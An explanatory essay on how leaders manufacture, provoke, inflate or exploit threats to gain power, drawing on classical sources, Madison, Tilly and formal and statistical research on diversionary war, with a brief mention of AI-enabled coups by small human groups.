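# How leaders use wars, enemies and emergencies to gain power, and what advanced AI changes

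## The argument, its parts and its history

A manufactured threat is a danger that a leader has invented, provoked or exaggerated. Writers since antiquity have argued that leaders, including elected ones, have good reason to manufacture threats, because a frightened public keeps its leader in office and tolerates powers it would otherwise refuse. Political scientists study one version of this argument as diversionary war, in which a leader starts or escalates a conflict mainly to improve his or her position at home. Many people know it as "wagging the dog", after a 1997 film in which a spin doctor and a Hollywood producer invent a war to rescue a president's re-election campaign.

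The film leaves most of the argument out. In full it is a chain of six claims:

1. A leader's position is weak, or the law limits it more than the leader would like.
2. The leader makes an outside danger, or enlarges one that already exists.
3. The public rallies. Political scientists call this the rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for a leader during a war or international crisis.
4. The leader ties domestic opponents to the enemy figure, the named person, group or state that is supposed to be the source of the danger.
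5. The law grants the leader new powers. Often these are emergency powers, which a government may use only while a declared emergency lasts.
6. The powers remain when the danger has gone. The general form of this claim is the ratchet effect: state power grows in a crisis and does not fall all the way back afterwards.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A leader in trouble may have no suitable enemy within reach, or may think a war is riskier than losing an election. The public may not believe the danger is real, or may believe it and blame the government. Opponents may be more warlike than the leader, which makes it implausible to accuse them of siding with the enemy. A parliament may support a war but refuse to grant the leader extra powers. If it does grant them, a court may strike them down, or the law may expire on its set date.

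So evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. A jump in the polls after a crisis isn't evidence that the leader caused the crisis, and an emergency law that survives for decades may have been passed in response to a real emergency.

### Four kinds of threat

The second claim hides several different acts, and they need different evidence.

A *fabricated* threat is one that did not exist or that its supposed victims staged. Suppose a president's own security men blow up an empty barracks and the president blames the country next door. Records from a newly opened archive, or a confession by one of the men, would largely settle whether the attack was fabricated.

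A threat is *provoked* when the hostile act is real but the leader tried to bring it about. For example, a prime minister might keep sending patrol boats into a rival's waters until the rival opens fire. Proving provocation requires evidence of the leader's intention, since patrols can have honest purposes too. South Korean prosecutors made an accusation of this kind over drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024. Former president Yoon Suk Yeol disputes the accusation.

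An *inflated* threat is a real danger that a leader describes as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. For example, an intelligence service reports that a neighbour might have a working missile in ten years, and the defence minister tells parliament that the neighbour will have one in two. The test for inflation is to compare the minister's statement with the intelligence the minister had read.

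An *exploited* threat is a real danger, fairly described, that a leader uses to obtain powers that aren't needed to deal with it. Terrorists bomb a railway station, the government reports the facts accurately, and a month later it has a law that lets it close newspapers. This threat is not manufactured, but it belongs in the discussion because it can have the same result as a manufactured one.

It is probably also the most common of the four. Nobody has a full count, but real dangers arise all the time, and a leader can use one without a secret operation, accomplices or a lie that might come out later. This makes it hard to condemn. Critics have no forged document to point to, so they have to argue about how much power the danger called for. Informed people disagree about that in good faith, usually while the danger is still present and the facts are incomplete. The leader may sincerely believe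 that the powers are needed, and anyone who objects can seem to doubt that the bombing was real.

### Greek tyrants

Herodotus describes an early case of a fabricated threat in the *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920). In the sixth century BC, two factions divided Athens, one from the coast and one from the plain. Peisistratus, who wanted to rule, raised a third faction and posed as the champion of the hill people. He then wounded himself and his mules, drove his wagon into the marketplace, told the crowd that enemies had tried to kill him on the road, and asked for a guard. The Athenians remembered his victories over neighbouring Megara and gave him citizens armed with clubs, who helped him seize the Acropolis, the city's citadel. In a later tradition, the lawgiver Solon saw through the trick and opposed the guard in the assembly, but failed to stop it.

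Herodotus wrote more than a century after the event, so his story of the wound is not an established fact. It also covers less of the chain than people who cite it often assume. The supposed attackers were fellow Athenians, not a foreign power, and by Herodotus's account Peisistratus left the offices and laws as they were and governed well. The law granted him only a guard, and he got his power from those armed men.

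By the fourth century BC the trick was proverbial. In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates mentions the tyrant's "famous petition" for a bodyguard while explaining how democracies turn into tyrannies. Popular leaders plunder the rich and then accuse them of plotting against the people, which is a way of tying opponents to an enemy. The accused may have had no such plan, but the accusation can frighten them into forming one, and they then become the oligarchs their accusers described.

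In Plato's account, the alarmed people put forward a single protector, who becomes the tyrant. Once secure, he "is always stirring up some war", and Plato gives three motives. War makes the people need a leader. War taxes keep them poor and busy with their daily work, which leaves them less time to conspire. War also lets the tyrant send free-spirited citizens where the enemy will kill them.

Translators disagree about when the wars begin. In Benjamin Jowett's much-quoted version, available online as Plato's *Politeia*, the tyrant first disposes of "foreign enemies by conquest or treaty", then makes new foreign dangers once the real ones are gone. Shorey insisted in a note that the Greek means exiled enemies, the tyrant's own defeated rivals, so foreign war replaces a struggle at home that he has already won. Shorey's reading fits the surrounding story better, since it deals with exile and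 return a few lines earlier.

Plato did not expect starting wars to keep a tyrant in power for long. The wars make the citizens hate him, and the bravest of his old supporters tell him so. He has to destroy them, and ends up surrounded by hired foreigners and freed slaves. In this account, the wars hardly rally people behind the tyrant. They keep him in power by exhausting people, and what popularity he has comes earlier, from cancelling debts and distributing land.

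Aristotle repeated the point in the *Politics* (1313b), where he says that the tyrant is fond of making war so that his subjects have something to do and always want a leader. He lists war among the devices of the harsher of two methods for keeping a tyranny alive, along with spies, heavy taxes, quarrels sown among friends, and building works on the scale of the pyramids, which also keep people poor and occupied. The gentler method is for the tyrant to behave, or seem to behave, like a king. *Aristotle on the Preservation of Tyranny* (2021) argues that there are two methods because a tyranny can exist with or without its subjects' consent, and each situation needs its own technique. If that is right, Aristotle's tyrant makes war to manage people who do not want him, unlike a modern president who hopes a war will improve his poll ratings.

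A few pages earlier, Aristotle, who disapproved of tyranny, had given good rulers very similar advice. He reasoned that constitutions last longer when citizens are afraid for them, so a ruler who cares about the constitution should "invent terrors" and make distant dangers seem near, to keep people as alert as sentries at night. A good ruler differs from a tyrant in whose interest the fear serves, but Aristotle offered citizens no way to find that out from the fear alone.

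### Madison

James Madison, later the fourth US president, applied the argument to the design of the Constitution. In June 1787 the delegates drafting it were quarrelling over whether small states should have the same voting weight as large ones. In the debates of *Friday, June 29*, Madison warned the small states that if the Union broke up, weak states would raise armies out of fear of strong neighbours, the neighbours would do the same, and the whole continent would come to resemble Europe. He said that the executive always receives great discretionary powers in wartime, and that constant fear of war tends to have the same effect. He cited a Roman maxim of starting a war whenever a revolt threatened, and called the means of defence against foreign danger the "instruments of tyranny at home". Britain had escaped this, he said, because as an island it needed less defence, and the kind it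 relied on was useless for oppressing its own people.

Madison's speech describes two mechanisms, and writers who quote it often treat them as one. In the Roman maxim, a ruler deliberately brings about a war. When frightened neighbours arm, armies and strong executives grow even if everyone is sincere. The speech is also slightly awkward for people who use the argument today, because Madison was asking the small states to give up power to a stronger central government on account of wars that had not happened.

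Madison's most famous sentence on the subject, in which he calls war the most dreadful of all enemies to public liberty, comes from his 1795 pamphlet "Political Observations". The blog Scholar's Stage describes the dispute behind it in *James Madison on War and Liberty*. Britain was seizing American merchant ships. Madison's party, the Republicans, wanted to retaliate with tariffs and other commercial measures, but the rival Federalists said this would drag the country into war. Madison answered that republicans had more to fear from war than anyone. He argued that war leads to armies, which lead to debts and taxes, and that the few use all three to dominate the many. War also gives the executive more discretion and more offices and honours to hand out. He concluded that no nation could keep its freedom amid continual warfare.

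As Scholar's Stage observes, the reply works only on a reader who already accepts that Madison's friends were lovers of liberty. The pamphlet is partisan throughout, and in it Madison accuses the Federalists of inflating a threat by raising a "cry of war" on an empty pretext. Its lasting part is the remedy of separating the power to declare war from the power to conduct it. Some Federalists had proposed letting the president raise an army of ten thousand men or more, and even declare a state of war, while Congress was in recess. Madison objected that the Constitution separates the two powers so that nobody will declare a war for the sake of conducting it. The rule targets the leader's incentive, so applying it doesn't require anyone to know the leader's motives.

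Three years later, under the Federalist president John Adams, the country was close to war with France, whose privateers were taking American ships. That April, in a letter excerpted in University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*, Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson that the executive is the branch "most interested in war, & most prone to it". On 13 May he suggested to Jefferson that it might be a universal truth that people lose liberty at home through provisions against danger, "real or pretended", from abroad. That phrase covers the exploited threat as well as the manufactured kinds. By 3 June, in a letter printed in Madison's *The Writings, vol. 6 (1790-1802)*, he accused the government of pressing hardest for war just as the chance of avoiding it improved.

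In July Congress passed the Sedition Act, which punished false and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president with up to two years in prison. The Virginia General Assembly protested in an address to the people of the state. It wrote that telling citizens to overlook usurpation at home until the foreign danger has passed is "an artifice which may be forever used", because those in power can always create more trouble abroad. A report in the same volume of Madison's writings notes that the Act was to run until 3 March 1801, so two elections of the whole House of Representatives and one of the president would take place under a law that shielded incumbents from criticism.

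On paper that is nearly the entire chain, described by people watching it happen. The danger was real, and the government did use it to obtain a power that the danger hardly required. But the people describing it were also Adams's political enemies, and events did not go as they feared. Adams sent new envoys to France and made peace in 1800, and later said he wanted no other achievement on his gravestone. Voters removed him that autumn despite the Act, which then expired on schedule.

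### Bourne and Tilly

Randolph Bourne, an American essayist who opposed his country's entry into the First World War, left "The State" unfinished when he died in December 1918. Its best-known line is "War is the health of the State." Bourne distinguished the state from the country, meaning a people and its way of life, and from the government, meaning whoever holds office. He described the state as the herd organised to attack or defend itself against other herds. He argued that most people barely notice the state in peacetime, but in wartime they identify with it and start forcing dissenters to conform.

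Bourne blamed governments for sliding into wars through diplomacy that no voter had approved. But his account hardly requires a weak leader to have planned the war. The pressure for uniformity comes from the public as much as from the president, so a war that began for any reason could produce the rally and the hunt for enemy sympathizers. The essay is a polemic, written while the government was imprisoning opponents of the war, and Bourne supported it with observation rather than systematic evidence.

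The sociologist Charles Tilly put the argument most bluntly in 1985, in the essay "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime". In a protection racket, a local strongman charges a shopkeeper for safety from damage that the strongman would otherwise do. Tilly distinguished a racketeer, who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, from a legitimate protector, who sells needed protection against a danger outside the seller's control, especially if competitors charge no less. He wrote that governments commonly simulate, stimulate or even fabricate threats of foreign war, and that to that extent they run rackets.

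The historical part of the essay covers Europe over the last few centuries. Rulers fought outside rivals, crushed rivals at home, protected their own supporters, and extracted the money and men they needed to do so. Extraction required tax collectors, courts and records, which grew into the modern state. Tilly thought this happened without a plan, as rulers tried to win the next war.

The qualifier "to that extent" is important. Tilly supplied a standard for judging a government, but applying it requires knowing how much of a particular danger the government made. States also protect people from invaders and pirates they did nothing to create, and a shopkeeper who pays for protection on a street full of thieves may be getting good value. The test is even harder to apply in a system of states, because each government's army is a real danger to the people next door and gives the neighbouring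 government something real to protect them from. Each ruler can therefore truthfully say that the danger came from outside, even though rulers together produce much of it.

Tilly also described a force that works against the last claim in the chain. Rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to bargain with the people who supplied them, and people who resisted hard enough won rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. People who study advanced AI have taken up the question partly because AI systems may come to do the work of soldiers, police and officials. That would weaken people's bargaining position and might make possible AI-enabled coups, in which a small group that no longer needs many people's cooperation seizes power. They also ask whether a leader could cite rivalry between states over AI, or the danger of AI itself, as a reason to centralise control.

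## Why a leader might gain from a conflict

War is an odd choice for a leader in trouble because it is expensive and deadly, its outcome is uncertain, and a leader who loses one is usually worse off than before. So the first claim in the chain, that a weak leader has a reason to want an outside danger, needs more support than the observation that frightened people rally behind their leader. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have written formal models of the leader's choice. In some models the leader is strongly tempted to fight, while in others that temptation rarely leads to war, mainly because other governments are also aware of it.

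### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated foreign policy as a problem of delegation, in which voters leave decisions about war to a chief executive who knows much more than they do about the enemy and the odds of winning. Since voters cannot tell whether a war was a good idea when the executive chose it, they have to judge by the outcome, and they remove executives who lose and keep those who win.

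This rule deters some reckless wars, but it also means that voters will sometimes dismiss a capable leader who made the best decision available and had bad luck. It does little to deter a leader who is about to lose office anyway, because dismissal is the worst punishment voters can impose.

Some invented numbers show how far the leader's interest can drift from the country's:

| Outcome | Leader's chance of keeping office | Value to the country |
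|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.2 | 0 |
| Victory | 0.9 | +10 |
| Defeat | 0.05 | −20 |

If the chance of victory is *p*, a leader who fights keeps office with probability 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.85*p*. This exceeds the 0.2 chance of keeping office without fighting once *p* passes about 18%. The country's average result from war is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is above zero only once *p* passes about 67%. Between those two figures, war improves the leader's chance of keeping office but harms the country on average. With a 40% chance of victory, for example, fighting raises the leader's chance of keeping office from 20% to 39% and leaves the country 8 points worse off on average.

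The gap comes from the leader's weakness at home. The leader gains from war when the chance of victory, *p*, exceeds (*s* − *d*)/(*v* − *d*), where *s*, *v* and *d* are the chances of keeping office in peace, after victory and after defeat. If *s* is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the leader's threshold rises to about 65%, almost the same as the country's. If *s* is 0.8, the threshold is about 88%, and the leader will avoid some wars that the country would gain from on average. Downs and Rocke looked for ways to deter executives from being too passive as well as too aggressive.

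Punishing defeat more harshly would do little to deter a weak leader. If voters dismissed every defeated leader, so that *d* fell to zero, the weak leader's threshold would rise only from 18% to 22%. Rewarding victory less would make far more difference. If winning a war raised the chance of keeping office only to 0.3, the same leader would want a 60% chance of victory before fighting. Real voters sometimes give leaders little credit for victory. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, points out that Winston Churchill, Bülent Ecevit of Turkey and George H. W. Bush all lost office in elections after winning wars, because voters thought them poor managers of the economy. But a desperate leader can't know in advance that voters will react like this, and may well hope for better.

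Downs and Rocke used the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for wars already under way. If the leader in the example is now losing, making peace counts as a defeat, which costs the country 20 and leaves the leader a 5% chance of keeping office. Fighting on has a 10% chance of turning the war around, but if that fails, the country will have lost 30. The country should make peace, since fighting on costs it 26 on average, but fighting on raises the leader's chance of keeping office from 5% to 13.5%. So the leader continues a war that well-informed voters would end. The voters created this problem by punishing defeat, which they did to discourage reckless wars.

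Neither version requires the leader to lie about the danger. The enemy may be real, and the leader may have had good reasons to fight it at the start.

### War as a test of competence

*War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides, 1995) offers an explanation, which doesn't rely on patriotic emotion, for why victory would help a leader whose real problem is the economy. In its model, voters care about how well a president runs the economy and how well he runs a war. They can observe how he runs the economy in any year, but they can observe how he runs a war only if there is one.

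Voters judge the president on the economy and on how well he would lead a war. Without a war, they assume that he is about as good a war leader as the challenger, so he wins if the economy does well and is certain to lose if it does badly (in terms of the earlier example, *s* is zero). When the economy does badly, a war gives him a chance to show that he is an unusually good war leader. It may show the opposite, but he would have lost anyway.

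In this model, voters know why the president might want a war, and the president knows no more than they do about his own talent for fighting one. A successful war still wins votes because it gives voters information they want.

Hess and Orphanides tested the idea on US data from 1953 to 1988. They compared first terms after a recession had begun with all other periods, meaning first terms without a recession and second terms. Second terms are a useful comparison because those presidents could not run again. According to Marginal Revolution's *War Politics* (2004), the probability of a conflict was 60% in first terms with a recession and 30% in the other periods, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

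The result is suggestive, but it rests on few presidents. Thirty-six years contain only nine presidential terms, and first-term recessions are rarer still. The definition of war was also broad, covering any international crisis in which US forces took direct military action that resulted in violence, so a brief clash counted as much as Vietnam. A recession might also lead to conflict in another way, for instance if foreign governments thought it a good time to test the United States.

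In a follow-up paper, *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* (2001), Hess and Orphanides modelled a president who cares somewhat about the country as well as about re-election. In this version, a president who can choose the size of the conflict keeps it small. US data from the Cold War fitted this version. It is probably more believable than the earlier one, because it requires a president to order a limited operation partly with the polls in mind, not to start a major war to win an election.

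Commentators have stretched the original finding much further. *The Dangerous Temptation to Use War as an Electoral Strategy* (Bini Smaghi, 2026) applied it to the US war with Iran that began that year. Bini Smaghi says the study covers ninety years, although the well-known figures come from 1953 to 1988. He also adds three later cases, Kuwait in 1991, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, each in the year before a first term ended. Three cases chosen afterwards are weak evidence, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is enough to explain the 1991 war.

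The Iran case fits the model poorly because President Trump could not run again. His second term would fall in the 1995 test's comparison group, which had fewer wars. Bini Smaghi points instead to the midterm elections due that November, and to Trump's remark to House Republicans that he expected a third impeachment if Democrats won the House. The administration said the war was meant to encourage Iranians to change their regime, stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and prevent imminent attacks on the United States and its allies. Bini Smaghi thought these reasons were inconsistent and poorly supported. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the real reason was electoral.

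Showing competence is also different from provoking a rally, though writers on diversionary war often treat them as the same. Haynes (2017), in *Diversionary conflict*, separates the two and argues that they predict different targets. A plausible reason is that a leader who wants a rally needs an enemy the public already fears or hates, while one who wants to look competent needs an opponent strong enough that beating it demonstrates skill.

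The two mechanisms also favour different kinds of threat. Fear can bring people to a leader's side before any fighting happens, so an inflated or even a fabricated threat might be enough, and it carries no risk of defeat. To show real skill at war, a leader has to fight someone. (A leader could claim credit for defeating a danger that never existed, but only if voters failed to find out, and the voters Hess and Orphanides describe are not so easily misled.)

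### What the other side does

The discussion so far has left out the enemy's choices. A foreign government can read the same polls as everyone else, and if it sees that a neighboring leader would benefit from a fight, it can avoid giving that leader an opportunity to start one.

Leaders with the strongest motive for a conflict may have the fewest opportunities to start one, because rival states avoid disputes with them. Political scientists call this strategic avoidance, an idea Alastair Smith developed in *Diversionary Foreign Policy in Democratic Systems* (1996). In his model, voters use foreign policy to judge a government's competence. A government that is certain to win or lose the next election has no electoral reason to distort its foreign policy, but a government in a close race does, and it leans towards force. Rival states expect this, so they postpone their demands and settle small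 disputes quietly until the election is over.

If Smith is right, researchers could find hardly any diversionary wars even though leaders are tempted to start them. But anyone who believes in the temptation can then explain away the lack of such wars, which is also what we would see if no leader were tempted. A better test is whether rivals start fewer disputes with leaders in trouble, as they should if he is right.

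Strategic avoidance can also fail. A rival may misjudge the leader's position or have an election of its own to win, and some rivals are too weak or too close by to stay out of the way. When the neighbours are behaving well, a leader who wants a crisis has to provoke or fabricate one, or exaggerate whatever threat remains. Strategic avoidance is therefore a reason to expect fewer wars and, possibly, more manufactured threats, although the neighbours' good behaviour also makes it harder to convince the public that a threat exists.

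Ahmer Tarar examined the other side's choices further in *Diversionary Incentives and the Bargaining Approach to War* (2006). In the bargaining approach, war destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. For example, two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, so war is worth 40 to each. Any division that gives each state more than 40 is better for both than war.

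Now suppose that fighting would bring the first state's leader a political benefit at home worth 15. That leader will accept nothing below 55. The rival would still give up as much as 60 to avoid a war, so the two can make a deal, but on better terms for the first leader. A deal becomes impossible only when the leader's private benefit from fighting is greater than the war's combined cost to both countries, which here is 20.

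This condition is hard to meet, but two complications make war more likely than we would expect from the arithmetic. The rival may not know how desperate the leader is, and so may offer too little. The rival can also only offer things like territory or trade, while the leader wants votes. If voters see a concession as a victory, however, it may win votes too, and the leader then does better by threatening war than by fighting one.

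In *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, Arena and Bak (2015) reasoned, contrary to the avoidance argument, that diversionary incentives should, if anything, make a leader more likely to become a target, and only under restrictive conditions. A leader who wants to fight will demand larger concessions, and a rival may prefer fighting to making them.

DiLorenzo, McBride and Ray (2016), in *Presidential political ambition and US foreign conflict behavior, 1816–2010*, found no apparent connection between a US president's wish for re-election and the chance that another state would start a dispute with the United States. This is some evidence against both strategic avoidance and Arena and Bak's view. But it comes from only one country, which is so powerful that few states would start a fight with it at any point in the electoral cycle.

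### What happens to leaders who lose office

In all these models, the leader's only aim is to stay in power, but the consequences of losing it vary widely. Goemans (2008) gathered data on how leaders left office and what happened to them afterward. About 8% of those who left in a regular way, such as through an election or a term limit, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed irregularly, usually in a coup.

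These figures are a correlation, and countries where coups happen differ from others in many ways. They may also understate the danger of a regular exit. Archigos, a dataset of leaders in 188 countries that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled for 1875 to 2004, records each leader's fate one year after leaving office. A former president who goes to prison after five years of trials therefore doesn't count as punished.

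Still, the difference is large enough to change the leader's calculation. In the earlier example, if office is worth 1 to the leader, safe retirement 0 and punishment −2, Goemans's rates make leaving office by regular means worth −0.16 on average and leaving by force worth −1.6. If leaders who lose office after a defeat lose it by force, and those who lose office despite a victory leave by regular means, victory is worth about 0.88 and defeat about −1.47.

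Two leaders who each have a 20% chance of keeping office in peacetime make very different choices about war if one expects to lose an election and the other expects a coup. Peace is worth 0.07 to the leader facing an election, who should fight only with at least a 66% chance of victory. Peace is worth −1.08 to the leader facing a coup, who should fight if the chance of victory is above 17%. A model in which leaders care only about keeping office would predict the same choice for both.

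Chiozza and Goemans (2011) make roughly this argument. They say that leaders who expect a regular exit have much to lose from an international conflict and little to gain, and that the opposite is true of leaders who expect violent removal. The example depends heavily on the assumption that defeat leads to violent removal. In a settled democracy, a prime minister who loses a war will most likely retire in peace, and the threshold falls back to 18%. But Goemans also found that conflict hardly affects a leader's risk of regular removal, whatever the outcome. If so, a leader facing an election gains little by fighting, even with a comfortable retirement guaranteed. He did find a marked effect on irregular removal, and concluded that the logic of diversionary war holds only for leaders who fear a coup or a revolt.

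Goemans suggests several ways war might protect such a leader. A leader who starts a war chooses when and where to fight, and can send suspected plotters to the front. Victory raises the army's prestige and its influence over the budget, so officers have less to gain from a coup. It also gives ambitious generals a respectable way into politics and makes it harder for plotters to persuade the troops to join them.

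His main example is Idi Amin of Uganda. In 1978 the economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president, General Adrisi, had a highly suspicious car accident, soldiers loyal to Adrisi revolted. Amin crushed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors who had fled there. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where there had been no fighting. Their commanders concluded that the dead were mutineers whom Amin's side had executed and left there to look like battle casualties.

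Amin said that Uganda had not intended to invade and had taken the area only as a precaution against infiltration by exiles. The case against him comes partly from his enemies, the Tanzanian commanders and Milton Obote, the president he had overthrown. But the revolt did happen, and Amin's own explanation also involves Ugandans he considered dangerous. If the accusation is true, Amin used a war to get rid of people who threatened him, as Plato's tyrant does with free-spirited citizens, except that Amin did not leave the killing to the enemy. He still lost power when Tanzania invaded in turn, and he fled into exile in 1979.

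The same concern can keep a war going. In earlier work on the First World War, Goemans found that German and Russian leaders kept fighting after they realised they were losing. He could explain this by what they expected to happen to them after they lost power, but not by their chances of staying in office.

### Democracies and autocracies

A leader therefore has this incentive only if they expect to lose office if nothing changes and a conflict could prevent it. The political benefit must also be greater than the concessions a rival would make to avoid a war, and defeat must not lead to a much worse fate than the one the leader already faces. Democracies and autocracies differ on nearly all of these conditions, with some more likely to hold in democracies and others in autocracies.

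A secure dictator has little reason to start a war to distract the public. Suppose his chance of keeping office is 85% in peace, 90% after a victory and 80% after a defeat. The differences are small because he can keep paying the few people he depends on, win or lose. He gains politically from war if the chance of victory is above 50%, which is lower than the country's threshold, but even a certain victory raises his chance of keeping office by only five percentage points. If he goes to war, it is probably for another reason, perhaps to take territory.

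In these models, an insecure dictator has the strongest incentive for conflict and may not need to win. Liporace models a government that uses war to deter revolt. People who would otherwise rebel hold back because an uprising would weaken the country in front of its enemy. The state of war itself protects the ruler, more than patriotic enthusiasm or victory does. One of Liporace's examples is the political scientist V. P. Gagnon's reading of the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s as a strategy for demobilising opposition at home. Such a ruler has good reason to prolong a conflict rather than settle it. But defeat is dangerous, because it gives officers a reason to stage a coup before the victors or their own government shrink the army.

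A leader who can leave office safely should be less tempted by conflict, and for much of history exile offered that safety. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) argues that the growth of international prosecution has made exile less reliable, so some leaders now cling to power to the end, such as Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Laurent Gbagbo of the Ivory Coast and Bashar al-Assad of Syria. Assad did eventually leave for Russia in December 2024, so exile remains possible for a leader with a powerful friend who ignores foreign courts. For leaders without such a friend, the prospect of a trial may deter atrocities, but it may also prolong wars once atrocities have happened.

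Elected leaders can usually count on a quiet retirement, so they have less to lose by leaving office. The evidence on whether wanting re-election makes them start more conflicts is mixed. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, 2013) reports that across 48 democracies with term limits, leaders in their final term started more conflicts than those who could run again, though recessions made conflict more likely only when the leader could still run. By contrast, DiLorenzo and colleagues found that US presidents started more conflicts when they wanted another term. Both findings are compatible with the worked example, in which the wish to keep office makes a popular leader more cautious than the country would like and an unpopular leader more reckless.

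Some elected leaders don't fit the democratic pattern. A president who expects a criminal trial after leaving office can be voted out, but faces a future closer to that of a dictator who fears a coup. Such a president has good reason to gamble on a war, but could also try to avoid trial by weakening the courts or postponing the election. Pointing to a foreign danger may make both easier.

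## Whether leaders in trouble start more conflicts

A leader can have a strong motive for a conflict and never act on it, so the incentive models need checking against what leaders have done. For more than half a century, political scientists have studied whether leaders in trouble at home start more conflicts, and they still disagree. Levy (1989), in *The Diversionary Theory of War*, pointed out that historians could name many wars that seemed to fit the theory, while statistical studies found little connection between countries' troubles at home and their conflicts abroad. Much of the later work tries to find out whether the historians saw a pattern that wasn't there or the statistical tests were flawed.

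### How researchers test the claim

A test needs a measure of trouble and a measure of conflict. For trouble, researchers have used low approval ratings, recessions, approaching elections, riots and strikes, and estimates of a leader's risk of losing office. A leader can be in trouble by one of these measures and safe by another. A dictator may face riots while the army remains loyal, and a president may be unpopular three years before the next election. For conflict, some researchers count only wars, which are so rare that a few cases can decide the result. Others count every threat or use of force, so a naval patrol counts the same as an invasion.

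It also matters whether the data describe countries or leaders. In 1953 the United States started a crisis with Guatemala. Harry Truman was president for the first weeks of that year, but his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, made the decision. A dataset with a single entry for "United States, 1953" can't distinguish a departing president from a newly elected one, although the theory makes opposite predictions about them.

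Trouble at home might lead to a conflict, but preparing for war can also cause trouble at home, by wrecking the economy and bringing protesters onto the streets. And if leaders choose wars they expect to benefit from, comparing leaders who fight with those who don't will make fighting look safer than it is.

Leaders also differ in their opportunities to start a conflict. American forces can reach almost any country, while many governments have no enemy within range or no army fit to attack one. Because neither starts a conflict, a desperate leader without an opportunity looks the same in the data as a leader without a motive.

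### American presidents

Ostrom and Job (1986), in *The President and the Political Use of Force*, treated the president as a decision-maker who has limited time and attention and so follows a simple rule instead of weighing everything. Using a catalogue of American military operations since the Second World War, they found that international, domestic and personal factors all affected the decision to use force. James and Oneal (1991), in *The Influence of Domestic and International Politics*, reported that domestic politics influenced that decision more than the international situation did.

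Chiozza and Goemans point out in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) that Ostrom and Job thought presidents were more likely to use force when high approval gave them a "popularity buffer" against failure. Domestic politics would then influence the decision to use force, but in the opposite direction from diversionary war, in which leaders fight to escape trouble at home.

Meernik and Waterman (1996), in *The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents*, objected that most tests of diversionary force divided history into equal periods and looked for uses of force in each, as though a president could find a suitable crisis whenever he wanted one. They also doubted that using force brought much political reward.

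Comparing years can give a different result from comparing crises. Suppose a president uses force in one crisis out of five, whatever the state of the economy. If a normal year has two crises and a recession year has four, the chance of at least one use of force is 36% in the normal year and 59% in the recession. A researcher who compares years will conclude that recessions make presidents fight, while one who compares crises will find no difference. Hess and Orphanides also compared periods of time, and the gap they reported was only a little larger than the one in this example.

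Meernik (1991), in *Presidential Decision Making and the Political Use of Military Force*, had already made the better comparison possible by listing 412 international crises in which a president might have considered sending forces. Using US data from 1953 to 1988, the same years that Hess and Orphanides used, Meernik and Waterman found little evidence of any link between conditions at home and the use of force. Meernik (2000) concluded that ignoring the problem may have led earlier researchers to find, wrongly, that presidents use force as a distraction.

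Counting by crisis can also miss manufactured threats. If a president in trouble at home provokes two extra crises and responds to them at his usual rate, his rate per crisis doesn't change, so the result doesn't show the provocation. To check for this, Meernik and Waterman tested whether domestic conditions brought on the crises themselves, and again found little connection. This is fairly good evidence that Cold War presidents didn't regularly provoke crises, but weaker evidence about any single episode.

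A doctoral thesis at MIT, *Diversionary temptations* (2003), had more mixed results, which may be the fairest summary of the American record. Uses of force were slightly more common in recessions, but less common when a president's approval was low for reasons other than the economy. Elections also made them less common. The thesis suggests that presidents have only a weak incentive to use force as a diversion, because the likely gain is small and they have other ways to improve their standing.

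### Leaders around the world

The United States is unusual in having a strong military and presidents who can retire safely. Chiozza and Goemans collected data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with an entry for each leader in each year. They tried to account directly for causation in both directions, since a leader's risk of losing office can affect conflict and conflict can affect that risk.

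They first estimated how likely each leader was to lose office and to start an international crisis, using background facts such as regime type, economic growth and the number of neighbouring countries. They then used the estimated risk of losing office to explain crises, and the estimated likelihood of starting a crisis to explain losses of office. To separate the two effects, they needed some facts that directly affect only one of the two outcomes. They assumed, for instance, that a leader's age affects the risk of losing office but not the willingness to start a crisis, and that the number of borders affects crises but not the leader's hold on power.

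Chiozza and Goemans found the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. Leaders at low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders at high risk:

| Type of regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

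The figures are estimated chances of starting a crisis in a given year. Democratic leaders and autocrats with the same risk of losing office are about equally likely to start a crisis. Democratic leaders start fewer crises overall, which Chiozza and Goemans attribute to these leaders' greater risk of losing office.

Their results may also explain why studies that use the economy as a measure of trouble disagree so much. Growth, which they measured by energy use, makes a leader more secure, and secure leaders start more crises. But growth also makes crises less likely in other ways. The two effects roughly cancel out, so a study that looks only at the economy's total effect can easily find none.

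A democratic leader at peace had a 17% chance of losing office in a year, compared with 9% after a victory and 15% after a defeat. These odds seem to give a leader in trouble a reason to fight, but they come from leaders who mostly had some choice about their conflicts and presumably avoided the ones they expected to lose. Leaders without a promising war available would have done worse.

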